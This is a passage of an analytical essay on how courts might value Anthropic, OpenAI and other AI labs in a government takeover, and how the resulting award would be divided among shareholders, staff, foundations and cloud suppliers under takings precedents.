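A court can start from Anthropic's share price, but OpenAI and the AI units of larger companies need an appraisal. Appraisers have five main methods, and all become less reliable when much of the value depends on AGI.

| Method | Inputs and formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed share price | Share price × number of shares | Few of the shares may actually trade |
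| Last private funding round | Price of the newest shares × number of all shares | The newest shares often carry better terms than the others |
| Comparison with similar companies | The lab's revenue × its peers' ratio of price to revenue | No other company is very similar |
| Discounted cash flow | Each future year's cash, reduced for delay and risk, then added up | Most of the value lies in years nobody can forecast |
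| Probability-weighted scenarios | Each outcome's value × its probability, added up and then discounted | Nobody can check the probabilities |

### Revenue, losses and price multiples

Most of these methods need a company's accounts, and Anthropic did not publish its accounts until October 2026. The figures below come from its updated filing of November 2, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

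| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost more than long-term ones, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

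The net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), most of the third-quarter loss came from notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the accounts treat that increase as a cost although no cash left the company. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran puts the same kind of charge at $72 billion for the first half in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). An appraiser who took the net losses at face value would therefore lower the company's valuation because of charges caused by its rising value.

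Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. It has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. They run to 2045, and $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *Anthropic市值衝破1.6兆美元 華爾街目標價驚現59與300美元極端對立*. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public.

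Investors often compare a young company's price with its revenue because it has little profit. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September was $35.3 billion. At the December 3 share price, the company cost 45 times that revenue counting only issued shares, or 62 times using the headline share count. But revenue has grown so fast that the twelve-month total is out of date. Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion, which lowers the multiples to 23 and 32.

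OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so any revenue and loss figures in it are not public. In *Anthropic*, a June research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated OpenAI's annualized revenue at $25 billion to $33 billion, which made its $852 billion valuation 26 to 34 times revenue.

### Share prices and funding rounds

A listed price is the best evidence available of a company's value, but only a small part of Anthropic's stock trades so far. Sirois (2026), in *If Anthropic Does This It Could Reach $130 By Year End*, suggested that the small supply of tradable shares could determine whether the price recovered from its November fall. Many earlier shareholders cannot sell yet, and the first large group can start selling on December 15. A January price would therefore be better evidence than one from early December, because it would also reflect the decisions of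 owners who could have sold but didn't.

A private lab's headline valuation applies the price from its last funding round to every share, as if all the shares were identical. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, tested that assumption on 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. They modelled the value of each class of share using its terms in legal filings. Reported valuations were on average 48 percent above their estimates, and 14 companies' reported valuations were more than double the estimates.

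The gap arises because the newest investors buy protection along with their shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and an investor has just paid $1,000 for ten of them, with the right to get the $1,000 back first. The headline valuation is $10,000. Now suppose there is an even chance that someone buys the company for $12,000 or for $800:

- At $12,000, the investor converts to common shares and gets $1,200.
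- At $800, the investor takes all of it and the other shareholders get nothing.

The investor gets $1,000 on average, so the price was fair. But the 90 common shares are worth $60 each, not $100, so the company is worth $6,400 on average, and the headline figure overstates that by 56 percent.

Other terms have a similar effect. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15 percent of the companies guaranteed recent investors a return if the company went public, and 24 percent let them veto a public offering at a low price. In 30 percent, the newest investors ranked ahead of all others. Common shares had none of these protections, and the headline price overvalued them by 56 percent.

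If OpenAI's March valuation were too high by the study's average, the company would have been worth about $576 billion instead of $852 billion. This adjustment is crude because most of the companies in the study were far smaller and their terms varied widely. A right to get $122 billion back first matters little if the company is almost certain to be worth several times that. An appraiser should read OpenAI's share terms and value each class of shares, as the study did.

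The government should also be careful not to count the same price twice. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. Amazon was applying the price from Anthropic's funding rounds, so its figure is not an independent valuation by a well-informed investor.

### When suppliers fund the round

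A supplier can profit from an investment even if it overpays for the shares. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for 2 percent of a lab, which gives the lab a headline value of $500 billion. The lab spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $5 billion to make. If the lab is really worth $300 billion, the shares are worth $6 billion, so the chipmaker loses $4 billion on them. But it makes $5 billion on the chips, for a net gain of $1 billion.

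The chipmaker has a reason to overpay for the lab's shares only if it could not have sold the chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, the investment brings it no extra sales, and it might even get the shares cheaply if the lab is desperate for a place in the queue. An appraiser would therefore need to see the supply contract and know how scarce chips were when the parties signed it.

Most of the companies that bought Anthropic's nonvoting shares in November are also its suppliers, including Google, whose cloud business has a $121.3 billion commitment from Anthropic. Anthropic and a few existing holders sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public at the same price, which provided a good check on that price. A private round dominated by suppliers has no such check, so the appraiser should either give most weight to what investors without supply contracts paid, or estimate what the contract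 was worth to the supplier and subtract that from the price the supplier paid.

A company's large investors can also be its large customers. Rolfes thought Amazon and Google might account for 15 to 30 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If they spend part of that money only because they own shares, their spending raises the revenue figures used in the other valuation methods.

### Comparing and forecasting

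The comparison method estimates a company's value from the prices of companies that already trade. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year, compared with 23 times for the internet company Cloudflare and 49 times for the software company Palantir, according to Tunguz's *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*. A lab expecting $50 billion in revenue would be worth $1.15 trillion at Cloudflare's multiple and $2.45 trillion at Palantir's.

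Neither company is a close match. Anthropic was growing much faster than both, but Tunguz notes that it needed far more capital and that nobody knew whether it would earn the profits of a software company or of a utility. The other labs are more similar to Anthropic, but their revenue figures may not be comparable. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to count some sales through cloud platforms in full, whereas OpenAI counts some only after subtracting the platform's cut. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, one lab records $100 and the other $80. At 20 times revenue, the same sale adds $2,000 to one lab's value and $1,600 to the other's.

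A forecast of profits avoids some of these problems. The simplest version, in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), multiplies Anthropic's 2028 revenue by its profit margin and by the price investors will pay for each dollar of profit. Revenue of $300 billion, a 25 percent margin and a price of $27 per dollar of profit would give a value of about $2 trillion. A 15 percent margin would lower the value to $1.2 trillion.

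Discounted cash flow is a more detailed way to do the same thing. The appraiser forecasts the cash the business will produce each year and divides each year's amount by (1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of years away and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return investors want for waiting and taking risk. For the years beyond the forecast, appraisers usually take a shortcut and divide one year's cash by the discount rate minus the long-term growth rate.

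Rolfes used this method in reverse to work out what Anthropic had to achieve to justify its $965 billion valuation in May. With a 12 percent discount rate and 3 percent long-term growth, it needed $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash in 2030. Taking the higher figure and ignoring any cash before then:

$135 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $1,500 billion in 2030

$1,500 billion ÷ 1.12<sup>4</sup> = about $953 billion today

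With a 10 percent discount rate, the same forecast gives about $1,317 billion. Lowering the rate by two percentage points, a choice no expert could prove right or wrong, raises the price by more than a third.

The revenue forecast matters even more. Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion just before it went public, using a 9.74 percent cost of capital, a 27.5 percent operating margin and revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. The offer price three weeks later implied almost exactly the same value. But his 2036 revenue estimates ranged from $0.2 trillion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, as 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports, so the close match may be partly luck. Rolfes's middle scenario in June had valued the company at $550 billion to $875 billion. Analysts working from the same prospectus have since set target prices from $59 to $300 a share.

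The finance academic Ludovic Phalippou thinks forecasting cash flows is close to pointless for a company like Anthropic. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), he accepts that forecasts can work for a mature electricity utility, but doubts that anyone can attach meaningful probabilities to Anthropic's cash flows in 2045. In a model by Cape Fear Advisors, even next year's revenue makes a large difference to investors' returns. Someone who bought Anthropic at $2 trillion would earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year over a decade if next year's revenue is $82 billion, and 11.4 to 13.9 percent if it is $193 billion.

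A court still has to value a company that has no share price, so it cannot simply accept Phalippou's objection. It can use a cash-flow model to check the price investors have paid, and ask an expert whose valuation is far from that price to explain the difference.

### The illustrative lab

A single forecast doesn't show that a lab could become either enormously valuable or nearly worthless. A valuer can instead list several outcomes and give each a probability. For example, an invented company, the illustrative lab, has three possible values in five years. In the highest-value outcome, it develops AGI and keeps a good part of the profits.

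| Outcome | Value in five years | Probability | Value × probability | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $10 trillion | 10% | $1.00 trillion | $0.50 trillion |
| Middle | $2 trillion | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.40 trillion |
| Bottom | $0.1 trillion | 50% | $0.05 trillion | $0.02 trillion |
| Total | | 100% | $1.85 trillion | $0.92 trillion |

The last column uses a 15 percent discount rate, which roughly halves a sum due in five years: $1.85 trillion ÷ 1.15<sup>5</sup> = $0.92 trillion.

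More than half of the value comes from an outcome that will probably never happen. If the government's expert puts the chance of the top outcome at 5 percent and adds the difference to the bottom outcome, the lab is worth about $0.67 trillion. If the owners' expert says 20 percent and takes the difference from the bottom outcome, it is worth about $1.41 trillion. Each percentage point changes the award by about $49 billion, and no experiment could settle whether the right figure is 5, 10 or 20 percent.

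The parties could also dispute the discount rate. At 10 percent the lab is worth $1.15 trillion, and at 20 percent it is worth $0.74 trillion. Venture capital investors often use much higher rates, but they usually apply them to a forecast in which the company succeeds, so the high rate accounts for the chance that it fails. The table already gives failure a probability of one half. A government expert who applied a 40 percent rate to the table's forecasts would count the risk of failure twice and value the lab at only $0.34 trillion.

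The award will look wrong afterwards whatever happens. The former owners will have received $0.92 trillion for something worth $10 trillion if the lab reaches the top outcome, and the public will have paid the same sum for something worth $0.1 trillion if it ends at the bottom. Neither result would prove that the valuation was a mistake, because it had to be made before the outcome was known. A government could reduce the problem by paying part of the award later, and only if the company does well, through a security called a contingent value right.

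### Whether a court would pay for the chance of AGI

Government lawyers could argue that a 10 percent chance of AGI is not the reasonably probable use that *Olson* requires, so the top outcome should be given no weight. Moving that 10 percent to the bottom outcome would cut the illustrative lab's value to $0.43 trillion.

The owners are selling a chance of AGI, which has value even if AGI is unlikely. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $1,000 can sell for about $100, and a court that awarded nothing because the ticket would probably lose would leave its owner about $100 poorer. Unlike the reservoir in *Olson*, the chance of AGI has private buyers every day on Nasdaq. The price they pay is therefore good evidence of what an owner has lost, even if most of that price depends on an unlikely outcome.

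An expert's own probabilities are much weaker evidence, because the expert has no money at stake and is usually paid by one side. For a private lab, the scenarios are more useful for testing a price than for producing one. If independent investors had recently valued the illustrative lab at $0.7 trillion, an expert who claimed it was worth $1.41 trillion would have to explain why the investors had thought AGI so much less likely, or what had changed since.

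Canada's takeover of the Grand Trunk Railway shows how investors can lose out when a tribunal looks only at earnings. The railway was in financial difficulty, and in 1919 parliament passed a law to buy its preference and common shares at a value that three arbitrators would set. Statistics Canada names them as Sir Walter Cassels, the chairman, Sir Thomas White for the government, and the former US president William Howard Taft for the railway. In September 1921, the two Canadians valued the shares at nothing because the railway earned too little. They refused to consider evidence of what it would cost to rebuild the railway. Taft dissented. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, rejected the company's appeal in July 1922, according to the Evening Star's *UNSUCCESSFUL APPEAL* (1922).

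The shares had a face value of about £37 million, and investors valued them at £4.7 million the day before news of the decision reached London and £2.4 million the day after, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *CANADIAN RAILWAY* (1921). The £4.7 million is weak evidence of what the railway was worth, because Parliament had already decided to buy the shares at the arbitrators' figure, so anyone trading them was mostly guessing the award. Even the £2.4 million probably reflected hopes of an appeal or a voluntary payment from the government.

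An arbitrator who applied the majority's approach strictly to Anthropic might award very little, citing the company's operating loss in its latest quarter and its $895 billion of commitments. That would be harder to defend than the railway decision. The arbitrators could estimate the Grand Trunk's earning power from its long record, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's shares also trade without any promise of a state purchase. The Canadian arbitrators were applying a particular statute and agreement, and their award does not bind American courts.

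The Canadian majority's refusal to consider rebuilding costs could help an AI lab's owners. By Rolfes's count, investors had put about $127 billion into Anthropic by June. Government lawyers might argue that no one should pay $2 trillion for a company that cost a small fraction of that to build. The owners could answer that a buyer who started over today would be years behind and lack the company's customers and staff, and that the majority was right to treat rebuilding costs as irrelevant to the value of a going concern.

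The Grand Trunk precedent would matter most after a crash. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that OpenAI and Anthropic might prove worthless as investments yet remain very useful to the public. Their essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes turning the labs into public agencies if that happens, without a generous payout for investors. This fits the law on compensation, under which the government owes owners for what they lose, not for what the public gains. But the market has not rejected Anthropic, so a government that took it now could not compensate investors as if it were worthless.

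### Deducting for harm

A government might also ask to reduce compensation because AI could cause enormous damage. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $50 billion. A buyer of the shares would not deduct that full amount, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. If the lab had $1 trillion to pay claims, its owners' expected loss would be 1 percent of that, or $10 billion, and the victims would bear the other $40 billion of expected harm.

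Fair market value is what a buyer would pay under current law, and that buyer would deduct only $10 billion. The government could fairly complain that the share price is higher because other people carry most of the risk. If Congress wants investors to bear more of the cost, it can require labs to carry insurance or make them strictly liable, which would lower the price for a legitimate reason. A listed price already reflects the claims investors expect, so a court should not deduct them again.

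Human extinction would make the shares worthless rather than create a liability, because nobody would be left to sue. In September, an Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). How much this risk lowers the value depends on which outcomes extinction replaces. If a 10 percent chance of extinction reduces the probabilities of all three outcomes proportionally, the illustrative lab's value falls from $0.92 trillion to $0.83 trillion. But extinction would most likely follow from very powerful AI. If it replaced the top outcome entirely, the lab would be worth only $0.42 trillion. Few investors seem to make this calculation, and the legal standard is based on what buyers actually pay, whether or not they have thought it through.

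### Whether the profits would reach shareholders

The $10 trillion in the top outcome represents the value of the lab's shares, not of AGI to the world. At 25 times annual earnings, the multiple Phalippou uses, the lab would need lasting profits of $400 billion a year. It could build AGI and still fall well short, because competitors might sell something similar or chipmakers and power companies might raise their prices.

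Analysts disagree about how likely that is. Phalippou notes that in March 2026 only 22 points separated the four leading developers on a popular ranking of models, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. He sees little to stop customers from switching. Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report for the investment research company Morningstar, expects Anthropic to earn more than its cost of capital for at least ten years because of its research skill, pricing power with businesses and long-term computing contracts. But price competition has already begun. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

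Governments would also want a share. If a new tax took half of what shareholders would otherwise get in the top outcome, the illustrative lab would be worth $0.67 trillion today, the same as if AGI were half as likely. The government could not assume such a tax to pay less, for the same reason that it probably could not assume a ban on training. But a buyer would allow for the chance of the tax, and a 20 percent chance of losing half the top outcome would reduce today's value by about $50 billion. Support for Senator Sanders's bill would be evidence of how likely buyers thought the tax was. Regulation that capped prices or required a lab to share its models would affect the lab's value in the same way.

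A nonprofit's claim on AGI profits is different because the nonprofit is also an owner. If the OpenAI Foundation is entitled to part of those profits, the other shareholders' stakes are worth less, but a government that takes the whole company still owes the full amount, including the foundation's share. The claim would reduce the total only if the government left the foundation's stake in place. Anthropic's public purpose could have a larger effect if its directors spent AGI profits on something other than shareholders, but the share price should already reflect that possibility.

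### What money would be worth

Even if shareholders received the full $10 trillion, what it would buy is hard to predict. AGI might make goods and services so cheap that an extra dollar hardly mattered. Investors who expected that would pay less today for a share of the top outcome. If they valued a dollar in that world half as much as a dollar today, the illustrative lab would again be worth $0.67 trillion.

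Money could also be worth more to investors after AGI. If AGI replaced most paid work, people might depend on what they owned, and shares in the company that built it would be valuable insurance. Investors might then value each dollar in the top outcome at one and a half times its present worth, which would make the lab worth $1.17 trillion. Either view would also change the discount rate, because investors accept a lower return on something that pays out when they most need it.

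A court has no good way to choose between these views. For a listed company it does not need to, because the share price already combines the opinions of people who hold each of them. For a private lab, the price that independent investors paid does the same. An expert who adjusted that price for the future value of money would risk counting the same consideration twice.

The insurance argument raises one problem that paying market value does not solve. If the government takes a single lab, former owners who want to keep their stake in AGI can use the compensation to buy shares in another, but if it takes all the leading labs, they cannot replace what they lost, however accurately the court has valued their shares.

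## Dividing the award among shareholders, staff and the technology companies that invested

After valuing a lab, the government still has to decide who gets the money. Public shareholders are the simplest case, since each of their shares receives the same amount. Other claimants may have a right to get their investment back first, shares they have not finished earning, or votes that carry no claim on profits. The largest outside investors are strategic investors, meaning they also do business with the company. Microsoft could lose a stake in OpenAI worth around $200 billion and, depending on what the government took, a customer that has promised to spend $250 billion on its computing services.

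### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Both figures come from the final prospectus, which leaves out the extra shares the banks sold in the offering, so the true percentages are slightly lower. At the December 3 share price, and counting only issued shares, Amazon's stake was worth about $230 billion and Google's about $210 billion. Zinner explains that Amazon's agreement with Anthropic limits it to 12 percent, but that Amazon can waive the limit.

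Several other suppliers have smaller holdings. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion, respectively, in Anthropic, and both bought more in the private sale that accompanied the public offering. Google invested about $10 billion in that sale, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.

All the shares in the private sale were nonvoting Class N shares, and Amazon's are too. According to Anthropic's registration statement, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. A government that took Amazon's shares might therefore get votes that Amazon never had, so it would have little basis for paying less for those shares than for Class A shares.

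OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its ownership is less certain. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the OpenAI Foundation 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent. Microsoft's quarterly filing for March 2026 also put its stake at about 27 percent, according to a summary on bubbles.town. These figures may predate the funding round that closed that month, in which OpenAI sold about 14 percent of the company for $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. If neither holder took part, Microsoft would now own about 23 percent, worth $197 billion at that valuation, and the foundation about 22 percent, worth $190 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a smaller sale in November that would hardly change the percentages.

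SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said it held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. It then agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would raise its stake to about 13 percent, calculated the same way. Nvidia also committed $30 billion. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), which would buy about 6 percent. A foreign holder such as SoftBank might have extra protection under a treaty, but that is a separate question.

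### The order of payment

If a company closes or is sold, lenders are normally paid first, then preferred shareholders, then everyone else. A government that takes only the shares leaves the lenders' claims in place but has to account for the preferred shareholders' claims.

Suppose preferred holders own 40 percent of the illustrative lab, and may give up that share of the price and reclaim the $150 billion they invested. Their choice depends on the size of the award:

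| Award | What the preferred holders do | They receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $920 billion | Take 40 percent as ordinary holders | $368 billion | $552 billion |
| $375 billion | Either, since the result is the same | $150 billion | $225 billion |
| $200 billion | Reclaim their investment | $150 billion | $50 billion |

In the last row, ordinary shareholders, many of whom would be staff, own 60 percent of the shares but get a quarter of the money. The government pays $200 billion however the owners divide it, so it could pay the money into court and leave them to settle the division there.

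Shareholders might argue about whether the liquidation preference applies. A company's charter usually triggers it when someone buys the company or the company closes, and may not mention a seizure by the state. If the government took the operating business, the award would go to the company, and its directors would have to decide what the charter required. If the government took the shares, a court could value each class separately at the price a buyer would have paid for it.

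That second approach gives the preferred holders more, even when the award is large. In the illustrative lab's bottom outcome, the company is worth $100 billion in five years. The preferred holders would then take all of it, $60 billion more than their 40 percent. The chance of that outcome is one in two, and the discount rate is 15 percent:

0.5 × $60 billion ÷ 1.15<sup>5</sup> = about $15 billion today

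A buyer would therefore pay about $383 billion for the preferred shares and $537 billion for the rest. Ordinary holders would object that the preferred holders would have received only $368 billion in a private sale at $920 billion. But takings law compensates owners for what they lose, and the preferred holders would lose protection against a crash as well as 40 percent of the company. The preferred holders seem to have the better argument, unless the lab was about to go public.

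Any such preferences at Anthropic ended when it listed, so every Class A and Class N share should receive the same amount. Any preferences at OpenAI will probably last until it lists, which it has put off until 2027.

### Shares that staff have not finished earning

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Anthropic's November 10 filing implied that options and stock awards covered about 2.8 billion shares on top of those already issued. Some of these options and awards have already vested. At the December 3 price, the 2.8 billion shares would be worth about $340 billion, before subtracting what option holders must pay for theirs.

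An unvested award is harder to price than a vested one, because it is partly payment for work the employee has not done yet. Government lawyers could argue that nobody has a right to such an award until it vests, and that an employee who might have quit or lost her job could only hope to receive it. The employee could cite *Almota* in response, in which a grain company was paid for a lease renewal it had no legal right to demand.

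Private buyers usually avoid the argument by converting unvested shares into a promise of cash on the same schedule. An engineer at Anthropic with 10,000 shares left to vest over four years would get about $303,000 a year at the December 3 price. A government should probably do the same, because a state lab would already struggle to keep its researchers. Paying her the whole $1.2 million at once would let her leave the next day, and canceling the award would give her even more reason to leave.

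Conversion deprives staff of any further rise in the share price, and the hope of such a rise may be why some of them joined. The promise should also cover anyone the new management dismisses, since otherwise the government could save money by firing people just before their shares vest.

### Votes, trusts and charities

The hardest rights to price at Anthropic are those that carry no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' single Class F share controls the election of the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and staff together overrule the trust. Staff votes are even less like an investment, because an employee who joins a competitor loses the voting stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

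The government would argue that it could take the trustees' rights without paying for them. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered a state rule that gave legal aid the interest on small sums lawyers held for their clients. It held, by five votes to four, that even if the state had taken the clients' property, it owed them nothing, because none of them could have earned any interest after costs. The trustees would also lose no money, because they have none invested in Anthropic and the trust exists to influence the company rather than to make a profit.

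The founders' claim to a control premium is slightly better, but they would have to show that someone would have paid for the Class F share and that they could have sold it. They would still get the full market price for their ordinary shares.

Rijo found two agreements that permanently give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of charities that own shares in the company. If the government took those shares, the charities should get the compensation, and Amodei should get nothing for losing the votes.

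The OpenAI Foundation would have a much larger claim. At the end of 2025, it held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it said the foundation would receive additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. A takeover would end the foundation's chance of receiving those additional shares.

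The government could argue that a tenfold rise was too unlikely to count. The foundation could answer that an unlikely payoff still has a market price, and the owners of any lab could make the same argument about AGI. Payment for the foundation's right to new shares should come out of a fixed price for the whole company, not add to it, because the new shares would dilute the other shareholders and the right therefore makes their shares less valuable.

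The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, and money cannot easily replace that power. The foundation was set up to make sure AGI benefits everyone. With $190 billion it could fund a lot of research and grants, but it could no longer stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Courts award money for property and would probably award nothing for the loss of this power. If Congress valued the foundation's oversight, it could give the foundation a role in the state project.

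### What the labs have promised their investors

The biggest contracts are for computing power. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

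OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI Compute Contracts* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. It counts $248 billion in Amazon contracts across OpenAI and Anthropic, of which about $138 billion is OpenAI's.

| Investor | Lab | Stake in the lab | Computing power the lab has agreed to buy |
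|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Much smaller | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 23% to 27% | $250 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 6% if it invests $50 billion | About $138 billion |

Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the terms the companies agreed in April 2026. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies may now get similar licences. OpenAI must also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20 percent, and Particle News gives the cap as $38 billion, though the companies have not published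 the cap. At those figures, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

An earlier version of the deal tied the revenue share to whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Without that condition, the revenue share is much easier to value, because a court would not have to decide what counts as AGI or when it might arrive.

The contracts already matter a great deal to Microsoft. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next quarter, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

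### When the government pays for a lost contract

If the government takes all of a lab's shares, the lab's contracts continue. Amazon would receive the market price for its Anthropic shares, and the state-owned Anthropic would still have to buy at least $110 billion of computing power from Amazon. If it didn't, Amazon could sue for breach of contract.

The contracts are at greater risk if the government takes only the business, claims a supplier's output or pushes a lab to cancel them. Four cases suggest when the government would have to pay.

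*Omnia*, the 1923 steel case, is the government's best precedent. The buyer got nothing for its lost profit because the government had only frustrated its contract, and had not taken over the contract or acquired the buyer's right to the steel.

A year later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924). A company had paid several instalments on a ship when, during the First World War, the government ordered the shipbuilder to finish it for the government instead and took the benefit of those payments. The Court held that the government had taken the company's contract and owed the company what a buyer would probably have paid for it at the time, allowing for the uncertainties of the war.

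*Armstrong v. United States* (1960) protects people with a legal claim on property the government takes. A boatbuilder working for the Navy failed to pay its suppliers, who had liens under Maine law (claims for payment secured on the unfinished boats). The government then took over the boats. Because nobody can enforce a lien against federal property without the government's permission, the suppliers lost their security. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had to compensate them for whatever the liens had been worth.

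The most recent case, *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), involved government pressure rather than seizure. General Motors and Chrysler ended many car dealers' franchises in 2009, while they were in bankruptcy and relying on government rescue money. The dealers said that the government had demanded this in return for its help. A federal appeals court held that this could be a taking if the government had coerced the carmakers. *Omnia* did not settle the question, because the dealers claimed that ending their contracts was the government's aim and not a side effect. But they also had to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the rescue, and the court sent the case back so that they could try to do so.

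#### Microsoft

Microsoft's licence would be its strongest contract claim if the government took OpenAI's models and barred everyone else from using them. Microsoft already runs the models in its data centers, so officials would probably have to order it to stop using them or to delete its copies. It could compare itself to the suppliers in *Armstrong*, or to the paper mill at Niagara Falls that was compensated for losing its right to draw water. The government would reply that it had taken the models and only frustrated Microsoft's contract to use them.

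Microsoft seems to have the better argument, because its licence is a right to use the property the government would be taking. But the amount might be disappointing, because a court would ask what another company would pay for the same licence until 2032, and that is less than it was when Microsoft's rights were exclusive.

Microsoft's claim to a share of OpenAI's revenue is weaker. If a state project stopped selling ChatGPT, OpenAI would have less revenue to share, and *Omnia* suggests that the government would owe Microsoft nothing for the loss. If officials kept selling ChatGPT but stopped the payments, Microsoft could argue that they had taken its money. In either case, the claim would be worth less than $38 billion, because OpenAI has already paid part of that sum and the rest would arrive over several years.

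*A & D Auto Sales* would matter most after a crash. Suppose OpenAI were close to bankruptcy, and the government offered to rescue the company if it canceled its Azure contract with Microsoft. Microsoft would have to prove that OpenAI had no real choice, and also that a bankrupt OpenAI would have paid for at least some of the computing power. Proving both could be difficult, because evidence that OpenAI was desperate would also suggest that its promise to spend $250 billion was worth less.

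#### Amazon and Google

If the government took Anthropic's business and moved it to state data centers, Amazon and Google would lose a major customer. Under *Omnia*, they would probably have no claim against the government, but they could sue the company left behind, which would hold the award for its business. The company might argue that the seizure excused it from paying. If that defense failed, their damages would come out of the award before shareholders got anything. Amazon, as a shareholder, would then bear 14.6 percent of its own claim.

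The damages should be far below the headline figures because they replace lost profit, not lost revenue. Amazon's minimum is about $11 billion a year. If Amazon kept 30 percent of that as profit, it would lose $3.3 billion a year for ten years, worth about $20 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. If it could rent half the capacity to others at the same price, the loss would fall to about $10 billion. With computing power as scarce as it was in 2026, Amazon might find new customers for nearly all the capacity.

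Anthropic itself could have a claim if the government requisitioned computing power from its suppliers. Besides its minimum spending, it has agreed to buy computing power based on Google's TPU chips, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Suppose part of this would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and the same capacity would now cost a new buyer $14 billion. If officials ordered Google to deliver it to a state project on Anthropic's terms, they would have taken the contract, as in *Brooks-Scanlon*, and would owe Anthropic about $4 billion. If they ordered the computing power from Google under a new contract, they could rely on *Omnia* and might owe Anthropic nothing. Anthropic would lose the same capacity either way, so the government's lawyers would have a strong reason to choose a new contract.

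#### Other suppliers

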